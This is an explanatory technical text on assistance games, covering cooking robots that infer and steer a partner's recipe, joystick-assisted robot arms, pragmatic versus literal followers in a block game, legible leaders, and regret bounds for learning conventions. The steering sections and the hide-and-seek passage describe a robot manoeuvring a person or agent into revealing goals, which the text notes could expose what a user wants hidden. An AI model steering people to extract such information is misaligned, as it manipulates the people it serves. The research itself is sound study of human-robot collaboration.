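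The robot looks three actions ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each point. It adds up scores only for its own turns. If it also counted its partner's, it would prefer plans in which she took the shared steps, and it would learn nothing from those. It also won't accept an unhelpful action now for the sake of a better one later, because its belief may have changed by then. Each decision takes two to five seconds on a powerful graphics card.

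Ghose and colleagues tried the method on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The researcher fetched berries and switched on the blender for a berry smoothie, while the robot brought yogurt and a glass. When the researcher poured the yogurt into the glass instead of the blender, the robot recognised the switch, fetched oatmeal and added fruit. With the same opening and switch, the Bayesian method struggled until the final step. This was a single demonstration with a partner who knew what the robot was meant to do. The researcher also had to say each action aloud, without naming the recipe, so that the system could record it.

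### Testing 870 changes of recipe

The researchers simulated three trials for each of the 870 ordered pairs of different recipes (30 × 29). They used three kinds of simulated partner. One never changed recipe, another switched once at a random point, and the third switched once and had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. Without mistakes, a run took 28.7 steps on average.

Besides the Bayesian method, the robot was compared with two methods designed for fixed goals. One steers the person towards *critical decision points*, where different recipes call for different next actions. The other, *information gain maximisation*, favours actions that most reduce the robot's uncertainty, with some reward for helping with the most likely recipe.

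When the partner kept to one recipe, the new method and the Bayesian one made their last wrong guess around the middle of the task, earlier than the other two methods. When the partner switched recipes, the new method was the first to identify the new recipe and the first to stop guessing wrong. It also added few extra steps with all three kinds of partner.

The partner who made mistakes was a demanding test. About half of the 28.7 steps are hers, so she makes between one and two mistakes in a run with only one real switch. The robot still did better than the Bayesian method, so any mistakes it misread as switches can't have hurt its performance much.

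It is less clear why the new method won. The Bayesian robot chose whichever action was most similar to its partner's latest one, judged by the recipes each would help with. It didn't plan ahead or steer her. The new robot both interpreted the past and chose its actions differently, and the study did not test the two changes separately. A Bayesian robot that also took the shared steps might have closed much of the gap.

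The simulated cooks were also easier to follow than real ones would be. They made only recipes the robot knew and switched only once. Someone who wavers between two dishes would be harder to help.

### What steering costs

Suppose the partner is equally likely to be following either of two recipes. A step that both recipes share is certain to be useful, because somebody has to do it anyway, while a step that belongs to only one of them is wasted half the time. The robot can therefore help while it learns which recipe the partner is following, until the shared steps run out.

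The 2026 study measured what happens when a robot puts learning first and its partner never changes recipe. A perfectly coordinated pair needed 18.7 steps on average.

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Shared steps and informative situations, using the whole history | 0.70 |
| Information gain maximisation | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
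| Bayesian Delegation (acting on the likeliest recipe) | 11.0 |

The robot that maximised information sometimes took very specific actions too early. In one demonstration, it fetched an onion while its partner was making a kale and tomato smoothie. But when Ghose and colleagues removed the part of the score that rewarded informative actions, the robot always chose the most general action. It kept putting off the steps specific to the recipe, and the task took longer.

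Even with the best method, the robot sometimes brought things its partner didn't need. In another demonstration, the researcher was making a nut chocolate parfait, but a version with fruit was still possible, so the robot fetched strawberries and blueberries. The pair took three extra steps, compared with eight to ten with the other methods.

A robot could in principle find the best balance between helping and learning by solving a hidden-goal planning problem like those described earlier, but *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) explains that the calculation is very complicated. The 2026 cooking robot instead adds two scores, one for general actions and one for information, with weights of 1 and 10 that the researchers chose by experiment.

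Counting steps also misses some of the harm a mistake could do. In this kitchen, ingredients never run out and a wrong action only wastes a turn, so a mistake loses about as much time as waiting would. In a real kitchen, pouring tomato into the yogurt would spoil the meal, and a robot that had to act on every turn, as this one does, could not wait when it was unsure.

Strict turn-taking also makes steering easier. If the person could pause to see what the robot does, or take several shared steps in a row before the robot got to them, the robot would have much less influence over which actions were left for her. She might also dislike always being left with the steps that reveal her plan. Researchers from the team played the cook in the physical tests of both studies, so there is no evidence on how other people would feel about being steered this way.

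A related planner also works on people who don't want to reveal their goal. The 2026 study included a game of hide-and-seek in which a robot tried to catch a second robot steered by a researcher. The seeker let itself be seen, which made the hider flee towards a point where its possible routes diverged. The seeker then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. It caught the hider in 27 steps on average, compared with 51 for a seeker that only chased and 66 for one that explored at random. An assistant that steers its user in this way could learn things she doesn't want to reveal.

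### How much the recipe list is worth

When none of the 30 recipes fits its partner's actions, the cooking robot concludes that she has switched recipes. But she might instead be making something that isn't on the list. In that case, no listed recipe would ever fit all her actions, and the robot could infer one switch after another while she followed a single recipe.

The same group used another cooking robot, BALI, to measure the value of the list. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the person begins with a loose preference, such as something sweet and healthy. A language model proposes dishes that fit her words and actions, and revises them as she works. The robot can also ask a question when its uncertainty outweighs the penalty for interrupting her, which is highest just after a previous question.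 The table shows the average number of mistakes in 967 simulated meals, each with a fixed goal.

| What the robot knew in advance | Mistakes without questions | Mistakes with questions |
|---|---|---|
| no list of recipes | 4.90 | 4.10 |
| the 30 recipes | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| the 30 recipes and many ways to make each | 0.12 | 0 |

Knowing the recipes reduced mistakes far more than asking questions did. With a larger language model and the ability to ask questions, the robot without the recipe list cut its mistakes to 3.12, still more than a robot that had the list and asked nothing. The cooking robot that detects switches has the advantages of the bottom row, since it knows every recipe and thousands of ways to make each, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would cope in an ordinary kitchen.

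### Letting the list of goals grow

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* replaces the fixed list of goals with one that keeps changing. A person moves a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot adds its own movement when it is fairly confident of her goal. If she has just opened the oven, the robot might add putting food inside to the list, which would have made little sense before she opened it.

The method is a *particle filter*, which represents a belief as a changing set of weighted guesses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a related method to model how people guess a half-spelled word. Here each guess is a goal such as "open the oven". A language model proposes the goals from a description of the scene and a record of the goals already completed or rejected.

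The system also has to decide how many proposals are enough. It asks the language model for many at once and groups together those that mean the same thing. If $n$ is the number of proposals it has processed and $f_1$ the number of goals that have come up only once, it estimates the chance that the next proposal will be one it has already seen as

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

It stops when this reaches 0.95, for example when only one goal has come up exactly once after twenty proposals. It then drops the goals that came up once and gives the others starting weights proportional to how often they appeared. A scene with many plausible tasks produces a longer list than one with an obvious next step.

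The joystick then changes the weights. For each goal, the robot works out how it would move to help, and compares that movement $a^F$ with the direction in which the person is pushing, $a^L$:

$$w_{t+1}(\theta) \;\propto\; w_t(\theta)\, \exp\!\big(\beta\,[\cos(a^L, a^F_\theta) + 1]\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose $\beta = 1$, and the sponge and the oven start with equal weights. If she pushes straight towards the sponge and the oven lies at right angles to her push, the sponge's weight rises to 0.73 after one update and 0.88 after two.

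The robot helps once a goal's weight passes 0.8. Even then, it contributes only a tenth of the arm's movement, so she can always override it, and she alone controls the gripper.

No weight may exceed 0.95, which keeps the robot ready for a change, much as the 10% switching chance did in the breakfast example. At 0.95, the odds on the sponge are 19 to 1. If she turns towards the oven, and the evidence favours it as strongly as it had favoured the sponge, the oven becomes more likely after three updates. If the sponge's weight had reached 0.9999, this would have taken ten.

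Sometimes the person pushes away from every proposed goal, so all the cosines are negative. The robot arm then stops helping and leaves her in full control, and the language model takes the failure into account when it next proposes goals. The cooking robot responds to the same kind of surprise by searching its partner's past for actions that fit another known recipe, whereas the arm can look for a goal that wasn't on its list.

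The robot still needs a way to help with a new goal. A language model writes a short program for each task, and the robot records how the person moves the arm when she does the task herself or corrects it. Those recordings guide the next version of the program.

### Twelve people with a joystick

Twelve participants used the system for tabletop tasks. They also controlled the arm without help and tried two other forms of assistance, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS combines the person's movements with those of a pretrained robot model, and participants told it their goal aloud. CASPER also infers goals with a language model, but takes over the whole task once it has inferred one. A task counted as a success if it took less than 90 seconds.

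When the robot already had suitable programs for a task, the new system succeeded more often and finished sooner than SAPS and CASPER. It also inferred the goal correctly more often than CASPER did. On new tasks, where it began without any programs, participants had to steer the arm through the entire first attempt. By the third attempt, they succeeded every time, compared with about 67% of the time with SAPS.

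That comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage, because participants repeated the new tasks three times with it, so they had practice as well as better programs. They succeeded about as often and as quickly when they controlled the arm without help, but they spent more time working the joystick. Eleven of the twelve preferred the new system, and the other preferred no help. Participants complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with wrong guesses, while the new system's light assistance was easy to override.

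The study tested a list of goals that changes as one task leads to the next. Participants had set tasks to complete, and the researchers did not report any trials in which someone abandoned a task halfway, as the cook does when she gives up on the smoothie. The arm should recover quickly from such a change, because the joystick gives it new evidence continuously and it can stop helping while it is unsure. The cooking robot sees only one action from its partner per turn, so it has more reason to reuse old evidence and to steer her towards a choice that reveals her goal. To do either, it has to know each recipe's steps, which nobody has written down for a goal that a language model has only just proposed.

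## The block-building game: actions that fit more than one goal

The cooking robot learned little from steps that several recipes share, so it tried to do those steps itself and leave the revealing ones to its partner. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analysed a block-building game in which a leader can reveal her goal with a step that fits several goals, but only if the follower assumes she chose that step to communicate her goal. If the follower assumes she is just working on the task, it may build the wrong shape whatever she does. Researchers disagree about which assumption a robot should make, because the more useful one also does more harm when it is false.

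### Two shapes and a shared move

A person and a robot take turns to build a shape from four blocks. Each has already placed one block, and the two blocks form a stack. Two shapes are still possible. The wide shape needs two more blocks beside the stack, and the tall shape needs one on top and one beside it. The person, who is the leader, places the third block, and the robot places the fourth. A third block beside the stack fits both shapes, but one on top fits only the tall shape.

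The team gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one. In the matrices below, the rows are the leader's moves and the columns are the robot's, both ordered side, then top.

$$R_{\text{wide}} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{bmatrix} \qquad R_{\text{tall}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

For the wide shape, both players should place their blocks at the side. For the tall shape, they should make different moves, and it doesn't matter who makes which.

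### A ceiling on what one action can reveal

A literal follower reads the leader's move as if she were building alone. Alone, a leader who wants the wide shape has only one good move, the side. A leader who wants the tall shape has two, since she can add the last blocks in either order, so the noisily rational formula has her start at the side half the time. If the robot gives the wide shape a prior probability $b$ and then sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

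$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With a prior of 0.2, the belief rises to 1/3, assuming the leader never makes mistakes. If she sometimes makes them, a block at the side is weaker evidence for the wide shape, and the belief rises less.

At a belief of 1/3, the robot expects 2/3 of a point from placing its block at the side and 4/3 from placing it on top, so it chooses the top, which completes the tall shape. If the leader had placed her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have completed it with a block at the side. Either way, the result is the tall shape. Whenever the prior is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half, and a leader who wants the wide shape cannot get it.

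The same thing happens in larger games. Suppose that the true goal has $k$ equally good actions and its only rival has $m$, and that the leader takes one that suits both. The belief can then rise no higher than

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}.$$

If $k$ and $m$ are equal, the belief doesn't move at all, as when the mother took two bowls from the cupboard.

The ceiling applies to a single action. In the block game, a move to the side doubles the odds on the wide shape from 1:4 to 1:2. A follower that could watch three such moves before acting would reach odds of 2:1, but the robot in this game has to act after one.

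### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get past the ceiling by having the players reason about each other. They build up the reasoning in four levels:

1. The *lone human* does whatever is best for her goal and ignores the robot.
2. The *literal robot* assumes that it is watching a lone human. It updates its belief accordingly and usually, but not always, takes the action that looks best.
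3. The *pedagogic human* predicts how the literal robot will respond to each of her moves, and chooses the move that leads to the best result for the team.
4. The *pragmatic robot* assumes that it is watching a pedagogic human, and works out which goal would have led her to make that move.

The table shows what the pedagogic human expects when the prior on the wide shape is 0.2. She predicts the behavior of a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes, as described by the noisily rational formula with $\beta = 1$.

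| Leader's move | Literal robot's belief in wide | Chance that it then places at the side | Expected points if she wants wide | Expected points if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| side | 0.33 | 0.34 | **0.68** | 1.32 |
| top | 0 | 0.88 | −0.24 | **1.76** |

A leader who wants the wide shape does better to place her first block at the side. One who wants the tall shape does better to start on top, because a block at the side would leave the robot less sure of her goal and more likely to misplace its own block. If she were building alone, the order wouldn't matter to her. The pragmatic robot can therefore read a first block at the side as a sign of the wide shape and one on top as a sign of the tall shape. If the leader always makes the better move, the robot can be certain of her goal after one block.

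The robot then places its block at the side in both cases, and the leader's block determines the shape. In a game this small, a robot with no beliefs would do just as well by always putting the last block at the side.

The argument depends on the literal robot sometimes slipping. If it never slipped, a leader who wants the tall shape would earn two points with either move and have no reason to prefer the top. When the robot's $\beta$ is 1, the top is worth 0.44 points more to her. When it is 10, the robot hardly ever slips, and the top is worth only 0.0025 points more. To choose the top 90% of the time, she would need a $\beta$ of about 5 if the robot's is 1, and about 870 if the robot's is 10.

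People are unlikely to calculate such differences. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that the pairing of moves and shapes can also work as a *focal point*, a solution people settle on because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting with no agreed time. This seems plausible, since someone who wants a taller stack may well start by adding to the stack.

### The 2017 model

Fernández Fisac, Gates and colleagues had set out this kind of reasoning nine years earlier in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). They took a model of how people teach and learn and built it into the assistance game. They looked for a pair of strategies in which the leader's actions are sensible given how the robot interprets them, and the robot's interpretation is correct given how she acts, rather than stopping the reasoning after a set number of levels.

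In one example, a cook wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot still believes she wants salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, and concludes that she wants soup. The cook acts the same way in both cases, so the robots reach different conclusions only because they interpret her waiting differently.

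With four recipes and a fairly reliable cook ($\beta = 5$), a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic cook made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a cook who ignored it. When the cook acted almost at random ($\beta = 1$), the rates fell to 29% and 24%, because her actions carried too little information for either way of interpreting them to help much.

The model may have more than one solution. If the leader can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, "blue means red" works as well as "blue means blue", as long as both players use the same code. Partners who play repeatedly can settle on a shared code.

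Finding a solution also took a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made it much faster. Earlier methods considered every possible rule for turning the leader's goal into an action. In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, where each player has four actions, that means comparing 64 combinations at each step for two recipes and over four million for ten. They noticed that a program planning backwards from the end has already worked out how the robot will respond to each of the leader's actions. The program can therefore calculate her best action for each recipe directly, which leaves only the robot's four actions to compare. In their solutions, the leader sometimes chose an action that was worse for the dish because it signalled her goal more clearly.

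### When one action is enough

The theorem of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac covers games in which the leader doesn't have to make that sacrifice. It has two conditions:

- Every goal has its own signal. The actions that a pedagogic leader would choose for one goal are not among those she would choose for any other.
- The signals are free. After any of them, the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

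If both conditions hold, the pedagogic leader and the pragmatic robot play the rest of the game as well as any pair could, and further levels of reasoning would not improve their result. With distinct signals, a fully rational leader's first action makes the robot certain of her goal. Because that action sacrifices no reward, the pair then earns as much as a fully informed pair would. No pair can do better than that, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

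A program can check the conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, which is no harder than planning with a known goal.

Many of the games described so far fail one condition or the other. In the paperclip example, the leader loses 0.02 points by signaling with one item of each kind. The first condition is stricter, because it requires at least as many actions as goals. AssistanceZero's builder has over 20,000 actions, but there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. The cook with 30 recipes would need 30 different opening moves that waste no effort, but most of her early steps belong to several recipes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case where a signal only narrows down the possible goals.

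### If the leader isn't teaching

Both the 2017 results and the theorem assume that the leader teaches and the robot knows it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot is wrong about this. They compared the joint score $U$ of all four pairings and proved that, whatever the task,

$$
\begin{aligned}
U(\text{pedagogic leader, pragmatic robot}) &\ge U(\text{pedagogic leader, literal robot}) \\
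&\ge U(\text{literal leader, literal robot}) \\
&\ge U(\text{literal leader, pragmatic robot}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Each line follows from a definition. The pragmatic robot plays the best response to a pedagogic leader, so no other robot does better with her. The pedagogic leader adapts to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a leader who ignores it. The literal robot plays the best response to a literal leader, so the pragmatic robot does no better with that leader. A robot that mistakes a pedagogic leader for a literal one therefore does at least as well as a robot that mistakes a literal leader for a pedagogic one.

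Their illustration has the same structure as the block game. A person shows a robot whether it may walk on the grass, and the robot already knows that the pavement is allowed. If both surfaces are allowed, someone who isn't teaching is equally likely to use either, while a teacher would deliberately walk on the grass. When the person takes the pavement, a literal robot that started at 50% raises its probability that the grass is forbidden to 2/3. A pragmatic robot becomes certain that it's forbidden, which is wrong if the grass is allowed and the person wasn't teaching but just happened to take the pavement.

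The following average scores give the ranking for the blocks too, assuming a prior of 0.2 on the wide shape and players who don't slip.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic leader | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal leader | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The 1.2 comes from the half of leaders wanting the tall shape who start at the side. The pragmatic robot infers that they want the wide shape and builds it.

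The ranking doesn't settle which robot to use, because that depends on how many leaders teach. In this example the pragmatic robot gains 0.4 points with a leader who teaches and loses 0.4 with one who doesn't, so it is the better choice if more than half of them teach. For other priors below 1/3, the share has to exceed

$$\frac{1-3b}{1-b}.$$

When the robot's prior for the wide shape is 0.3, it is enough for one leader in seven to be a teacher. At a prior of 0.05, nearly nine in ten have to be teachers. When the robot starts with a strong belief in the tall shape, leaders who want the wide one are rare, so the robot gains much less from understanding them than it could lose by misreading everyone else.

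### How people teach

People act differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) compared people doing a task with people showing it to a partner. They point out that a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" would do better to give the examples 2, 18 and 202 than to give 2 three times. In their first experiment, 59 people walked to one of three goals on a grid. For two of the goals, some routes ruled out the alternatives earlier than others. People showing the task took the routes that ruled out alternatives earlier in 1.8 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.1 for people just doing it.

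The second experiment used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points when stepped on, so there were eight possible sets of rules. People doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people demonstrating it wandered through all the safe colours or went back and forth across the border between two of them.

Milli and Dragan gave these recordings to literal and pragmatic robots and measured how often each identified the right set of rules. With people who were just doing the task, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the theorem predicts. Unexpectedly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot when both learned from teachers, although that difference wasn't significant. With simulated teachers that followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic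 robot did better than the literal one. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports a similar advantage in simulation, where a pragmatic learner with a pedagogic teacher reached a perfect score about twice as fast as a literal learner with a naive one.

Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model described only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. In a simulation with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

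They also tried to repair the pragmatic robot by giving it a blend of the two models, which predicted the teachers' actions far better than either did alone. Its accuracy didn't improve. They explain that a model can be better at predicting actions from goals and yet worse at inferring goals from actions, and they prove it with a small example. One model matches the frequencies of nine observed actions exactly, and the other distorts them. When each is used to work backwards, the accurate model gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.125 and the distorted one gives them 0.148. (The paper prints the second figure with one factor too many, which would reverse the order.)

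However, the example depends on a second mistake. Both models start from even odds, although one goal was behind six of the nine actions, and the distortion happens to make up for that. With the correct starting odds of two to one, the accurate model does better, by 0.148 to 0.128. A robot's assumptions about which goals are common can therefore matter as much as its assumptions about how people act on them.

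A robot might instead estimate how deeply each partner reasons. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried this with language-model agents in games where both players know the goal. In one game, the two agents score only if they choose different options. When each agent assumed that the other wasn't thinking about it at all, they scored 0 out of 75, because after each failure each expected the other to change its choice and kept its own. When one reasoned exactly one level deeper than the other, they scored 75. An agent that estimated its partner's depth from past rounds scored at least 70 with every partner of fixed depth. Two copies of the simplest version of this agent scored 0 together because each kept adjusting to the other. People who are partly teaching and partly doing the task would be harder to classify than partners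 that always reason to the same depth.

### The 2026 reply

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan with a different standard. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to the leader's cues, whether or not it is right about her, and this gives her more control over the result. They call such a robot corrigible, which Lazarski (2026) explains as "responsive to correction" in *One Step to Alignment*, an earlier thesis on the same game. This is a modest sense of the word, since the leader corrects the robot's starting belief with a single block and cannot undo what it then builds.

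The block game supports the claim about control. With a literal robot and a prior below 1/3, the leader gets the tall shape whatever she does, so experience can't help her get the wide one. With the pragmatic robot she can get either, so if she starts at the side and gets a wide shape she didn't want, she can start on top next time.

This doesn't refute the theorem, because Milli and Dragan compare average scores for leaders who act in a given way. On that measure, the pragmatic robot still earns less with a literal leader than the literal robot does, 1.2 points against 1.6. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also say that pragmatic robots avoid the overconfidence of literal ones. But when a literal leader places a block at the side, the pragmatic robot is the overconfident one. It assigns the wide shape a probability of 1, when the correct probability is 1/3.

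The reply is strongest for a robot that works with the same person for a long time, because she can learn how it interprets her actions, and weakest for one that meets a stranger once or whose mistakes do lasting damage. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in calculations, across a range of priors and levels of rationality, so nobody yet knows how quickly people would learn the signals. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier to teach, which may mean simpler ones. The robot that always puts the last block at the side would fit that description, and it gives the leader as much control as the pragmatic robot does.

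### Leaders who make themselves clear

If the leader is a machine, a designer who can't rely on a pragmatic follower can train the leader to be *legible*, meaning that an observer can tell its goal early. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) tested this with two simulated agents that had to complete a series of objectives in an order only the leader knew. The follower used Bayes' rule to infer the next objective from the leader's movements.

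The researchers trained one leader to do the task as well as possible and another to be legible. For each action $a$ in state $s$, the legible leader earned

$$R_{\text{legible}}(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid s, \theta')},$$

which is the belief in the true objective $\theta$ that an observer would reach from that action alone, if all objectives had been equally likely. On its way to one apple, such a leader keeps well clear of the others, even if the direct route passes close to them.

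In the first game, the two agents collected six food items, and both had to be next to an item to pick it up. The researchers ran about 250 matched trials on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with the legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the sizes. On the other two, the difference was about one step (38 against 39, and 54 against 55). The legible leader's followers also usually identified the next item sooner, by up to a step on the smaller grids and by 8 to 17 steps per item on the three largest. The leader had more room on those grids to choose a route that revealed its target.

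The second game, in which two hunters had to catch seven fleeing prey, gave the opposite pattern. On the smallest grid, the team with the legible leader needed about 90 steps and the other team about 113. On the two larger grids, the teams did equally well, both needing about 135 steps on one and 315 on the other. Faria and colleagues think that a detour gives the prey time to gather, which makes them harder to catch, so on a large grid the delay cancels the follower's benefit from knowing the target.

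These teams roughly match a pedagogic leader paired with a literal follower, a combination that Milli and Dragan proved can't do worse than a literal pair. Their proof assumes that the leader tries to maximize the joint score. But the legible leader got its reward for being clear, whether or not clarity helped, so it had no incentive to stop signalling when the detours became too long.

*Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulates a leader that does stop signalling. Two agents have to meet at a red or a blue button in a maze, and only the leader knows which. The short route takes three moves, but the first two are the same for both buttons. The long route takes five and reveals the colour at once. The leader weighs the length of the route against its estimate of the follower's uncertainty. It mostly took the long route in the first few rounds, and by about the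 tenth round the short one had become more likely. Maisto and colleagues report that people in an earlier experiment with a similar maze also took the short route mainly when they thought their partner already knew the colour.

### A signal that leaves no doubt

None of these leaders changed goal without warning. Faria's objectives changed only when the team had collected an item or caught its prey, which the follower could see. An unannounced switch would be especially difficult for a pragmatic follower, because under the theorem it becomes completely certain of the goal after one step.

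Suppose the pair finishes a tall shape and starts on another four blocks, and the leader now wants the wide one. Her earlier signal has reduced the robot's belief in the wide shape to zero. She places her block at the side, as before. No evidence can raise a belief from zero, so this robot is now as hard to redirect as the literal robot was. It puts its block on top and builds a second tall shape.

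The certainty also weakens the signal. The theorem's result for the block game holds for any prior between 0 and 1, but not at 0. With a prior of 0.2 on the wide shape, a leader who wants the tall one gains 0.44 points by avoiding the ambiguous move. At 0.01 she gains only 0.017. At 0 she gains nothing, so a block at the side no longer rules out the tall shape.

The robot can fix this by allowing for switches, as the dog's program did in the ghost game. If it assumes a 20% chance of a switch, its belief in the wide shape returns to 0.2 and the signals work as they did at the start. Even a 1% chance would be enough with a leader who never slipped. But at 1%, a noisily rational leader would need a $\beta$ of about 130, instead of 5, to choose the top 90% of the time when she wants the tall shape. A pragmatic follower therefore has to keep enough doubt for the leader's signals to stay readable,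 which takes more than keeping every belief above zero.

Maisto and colleagues had the same problem. Their agents often ended a round completely sure of the goal, so the researchers capped each belief at 0.7 before the next round. In a version without a fixed leader, they occasionally changed one agent's belief about the goal by hand, and the pair usually agreed again within one or a few rounds.

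A designer may not know how often people switch goals. *Agents and Devices* (2018) avoids choosing a fixed rate by setting the chance of a switch at step $t$ to $1/(t+1)$. This rule gives a probability of 1 in 101 to a leader keeping one goal for 100 steps, while a constant 10% chance of switching gives about 1 in 38,000. The rule therefore suits leaders who don't change their minds much better. But by the hundredth step it allows only about a 1% chance of a switch, and at that level the block leader's signal is already hard to read.

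## Repeated assistance games: how much is lost while both partners learn

The robot in the block game started with a theory of how its partner chooses her moves. A mother and son who have never worked together have no such theory, and they may need many meals to settle what each of her actions should mean. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how much such a pair loses while both are learning. Their learning methods are the first for repeated assistance games that run in reasonable time and have a proven limit on the loss. The limit is low if the leader rarely changes what her actions mean and the follower adapts quickly when she does. It is lower still if they have agreed on a code for announcing such changes. However, the researchers measure the loss against only 63% of what the best pair could earn.

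### A new preference every round

The game lasts for $T$ rounds. In each round, the leader sees the current preference $\theta_t$ and acts. The follower sees her action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the two actions and the preference. The preference may change from one round to the next.

The follower also sees the reward for the response it chose, but not what other responses would have earned, so it has to learn by trial and error which response suits each of the leader's actions. The leader can work out all these rewards because she knows the preference and the reward rule.

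Suppose the mother can tap the table once or twice, and the son then brings one of three trays. If the tray suits the meal she has in mind, they gain a point. The taps have no effect on the meal, so they serve only as signals.

The meal can change every round as long as the taps keep the same meaning, because she taps again each time. The dog in the ghost game and the cooking robot had to notice when old evidence no longer applied, but this follower carries no evidence about the goal from one round to the next. It has to learn the *convention*, meaning which tray to bring for one tap and which for two.

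The main results also require the leader's whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, so the players' actions can't influence what the leader wants later.

### The best fixed pair

A policy for the leader, $\pi_L$, gives an action for every preference, and a policy for the follower, $\pi_F$, gives a response to every action. *Assistance regret* compares what the players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds:

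$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_L,\,\pi_F} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_L, \pi_F; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_L^{t}, \pi_F^{t}; \theta_t)$$

Here $\pi_L^t$ and $\pi_F^t$ are the policies the players used in round $t$, and $\alpha$ is the share of the benchmark they have to match. With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary regret. The new methods use $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 8,000 points, players who earn 5,057 have no regret in this sense, although they are almost 3,000 points short.

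The benchmark is what the two partners would earn with the best single pair of policies, chosen with all $T$ preferences known in advance and used in every round. The leader's policy already allows for different preferences, so keeping the pair fixed is less restrictive than it sounds. The benchmark is still well below what a follower that could see the goal would earn. With two signals, for example, the son can bring only two of the three trays, however well he and his mother have chosen them.

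Players who learn can sometimes beat the benchmark. If the mother makes only breakfasts for the first half of the game and only dinners for the second, a fixed pair has to divide its two signals between breakfasts and dinners, while a pair that changes its convention halfway can use both signals for whichever meal she is making.

### Two signals for eight meals

The factor is 63% because a good convention is hard to find when there are few signals and many preferences. Suppose the mother makes eight meals equally often.

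| Tray | Meals it suits |
|---|---|
| sweet | cereal, porridge, pancakes, waffles |
| savoury | soup, stew, curry, chilli |
| mixed | cereal, porridge, soup, stew |

The mother has 2⁸ = 256 policies and the son has 3² = 9, which makes 2,304 pairs. But once the son's responses are fixed, the mother's best policy is to use whichever signal brings a suitable tray for each meal, so it is enough to search the son's nine policies. In this example, that means choosing the two trays that suit the most meals between them, and the sweet and savoury trays cover all eight.

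Computer scientists call this *maximum coverage*, the problem of choosing $k$ sets from a collection so that together they contain as many items as possible. A natural shortcut, the *greedy* method, is to choose the largest set first and then keep adding whichever set contributes the most new items. The trays tie at four meals each, so this method may start with the mixed one. Either of the others then adds only two meals, for a total of six out of eight, or 75%.

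The greedy method never does worse than this with two sets. Chekuri (2018), in *CS 583*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof. The best $k$ sets between them contain everything that the greedy method still lacks to match them, so at least one of those sets contains a $k$-th of it. Each choice therefore closes at least a $k$-th of the remaining gap, and after $k$ choices the greedy method has reached at least

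$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k}$$

of the best total. This is 75% for two sets, 70% for three and 65% for ten, and it approaches $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, as $k$ grows.

Feige, in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, proved in 1998 that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share for every $k$ unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that any coverage problem can be rewritten as an assistance game like the one with the trays. An efficient pair of learners with a better guarantee would therefore solve problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. (Because the learners may act at random, the proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.)

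The obstacle is computing time, so it matters little in small games. A program can compare the nine policies in the example and find the best. But with ten signals and fifty trays, there are about ten billion ways to choose ten different trays. Even then, 63% is only the worst-case guarantee for an efficient method, which may do much better on an ordinary set of meals.

### Learning with shares of a tray

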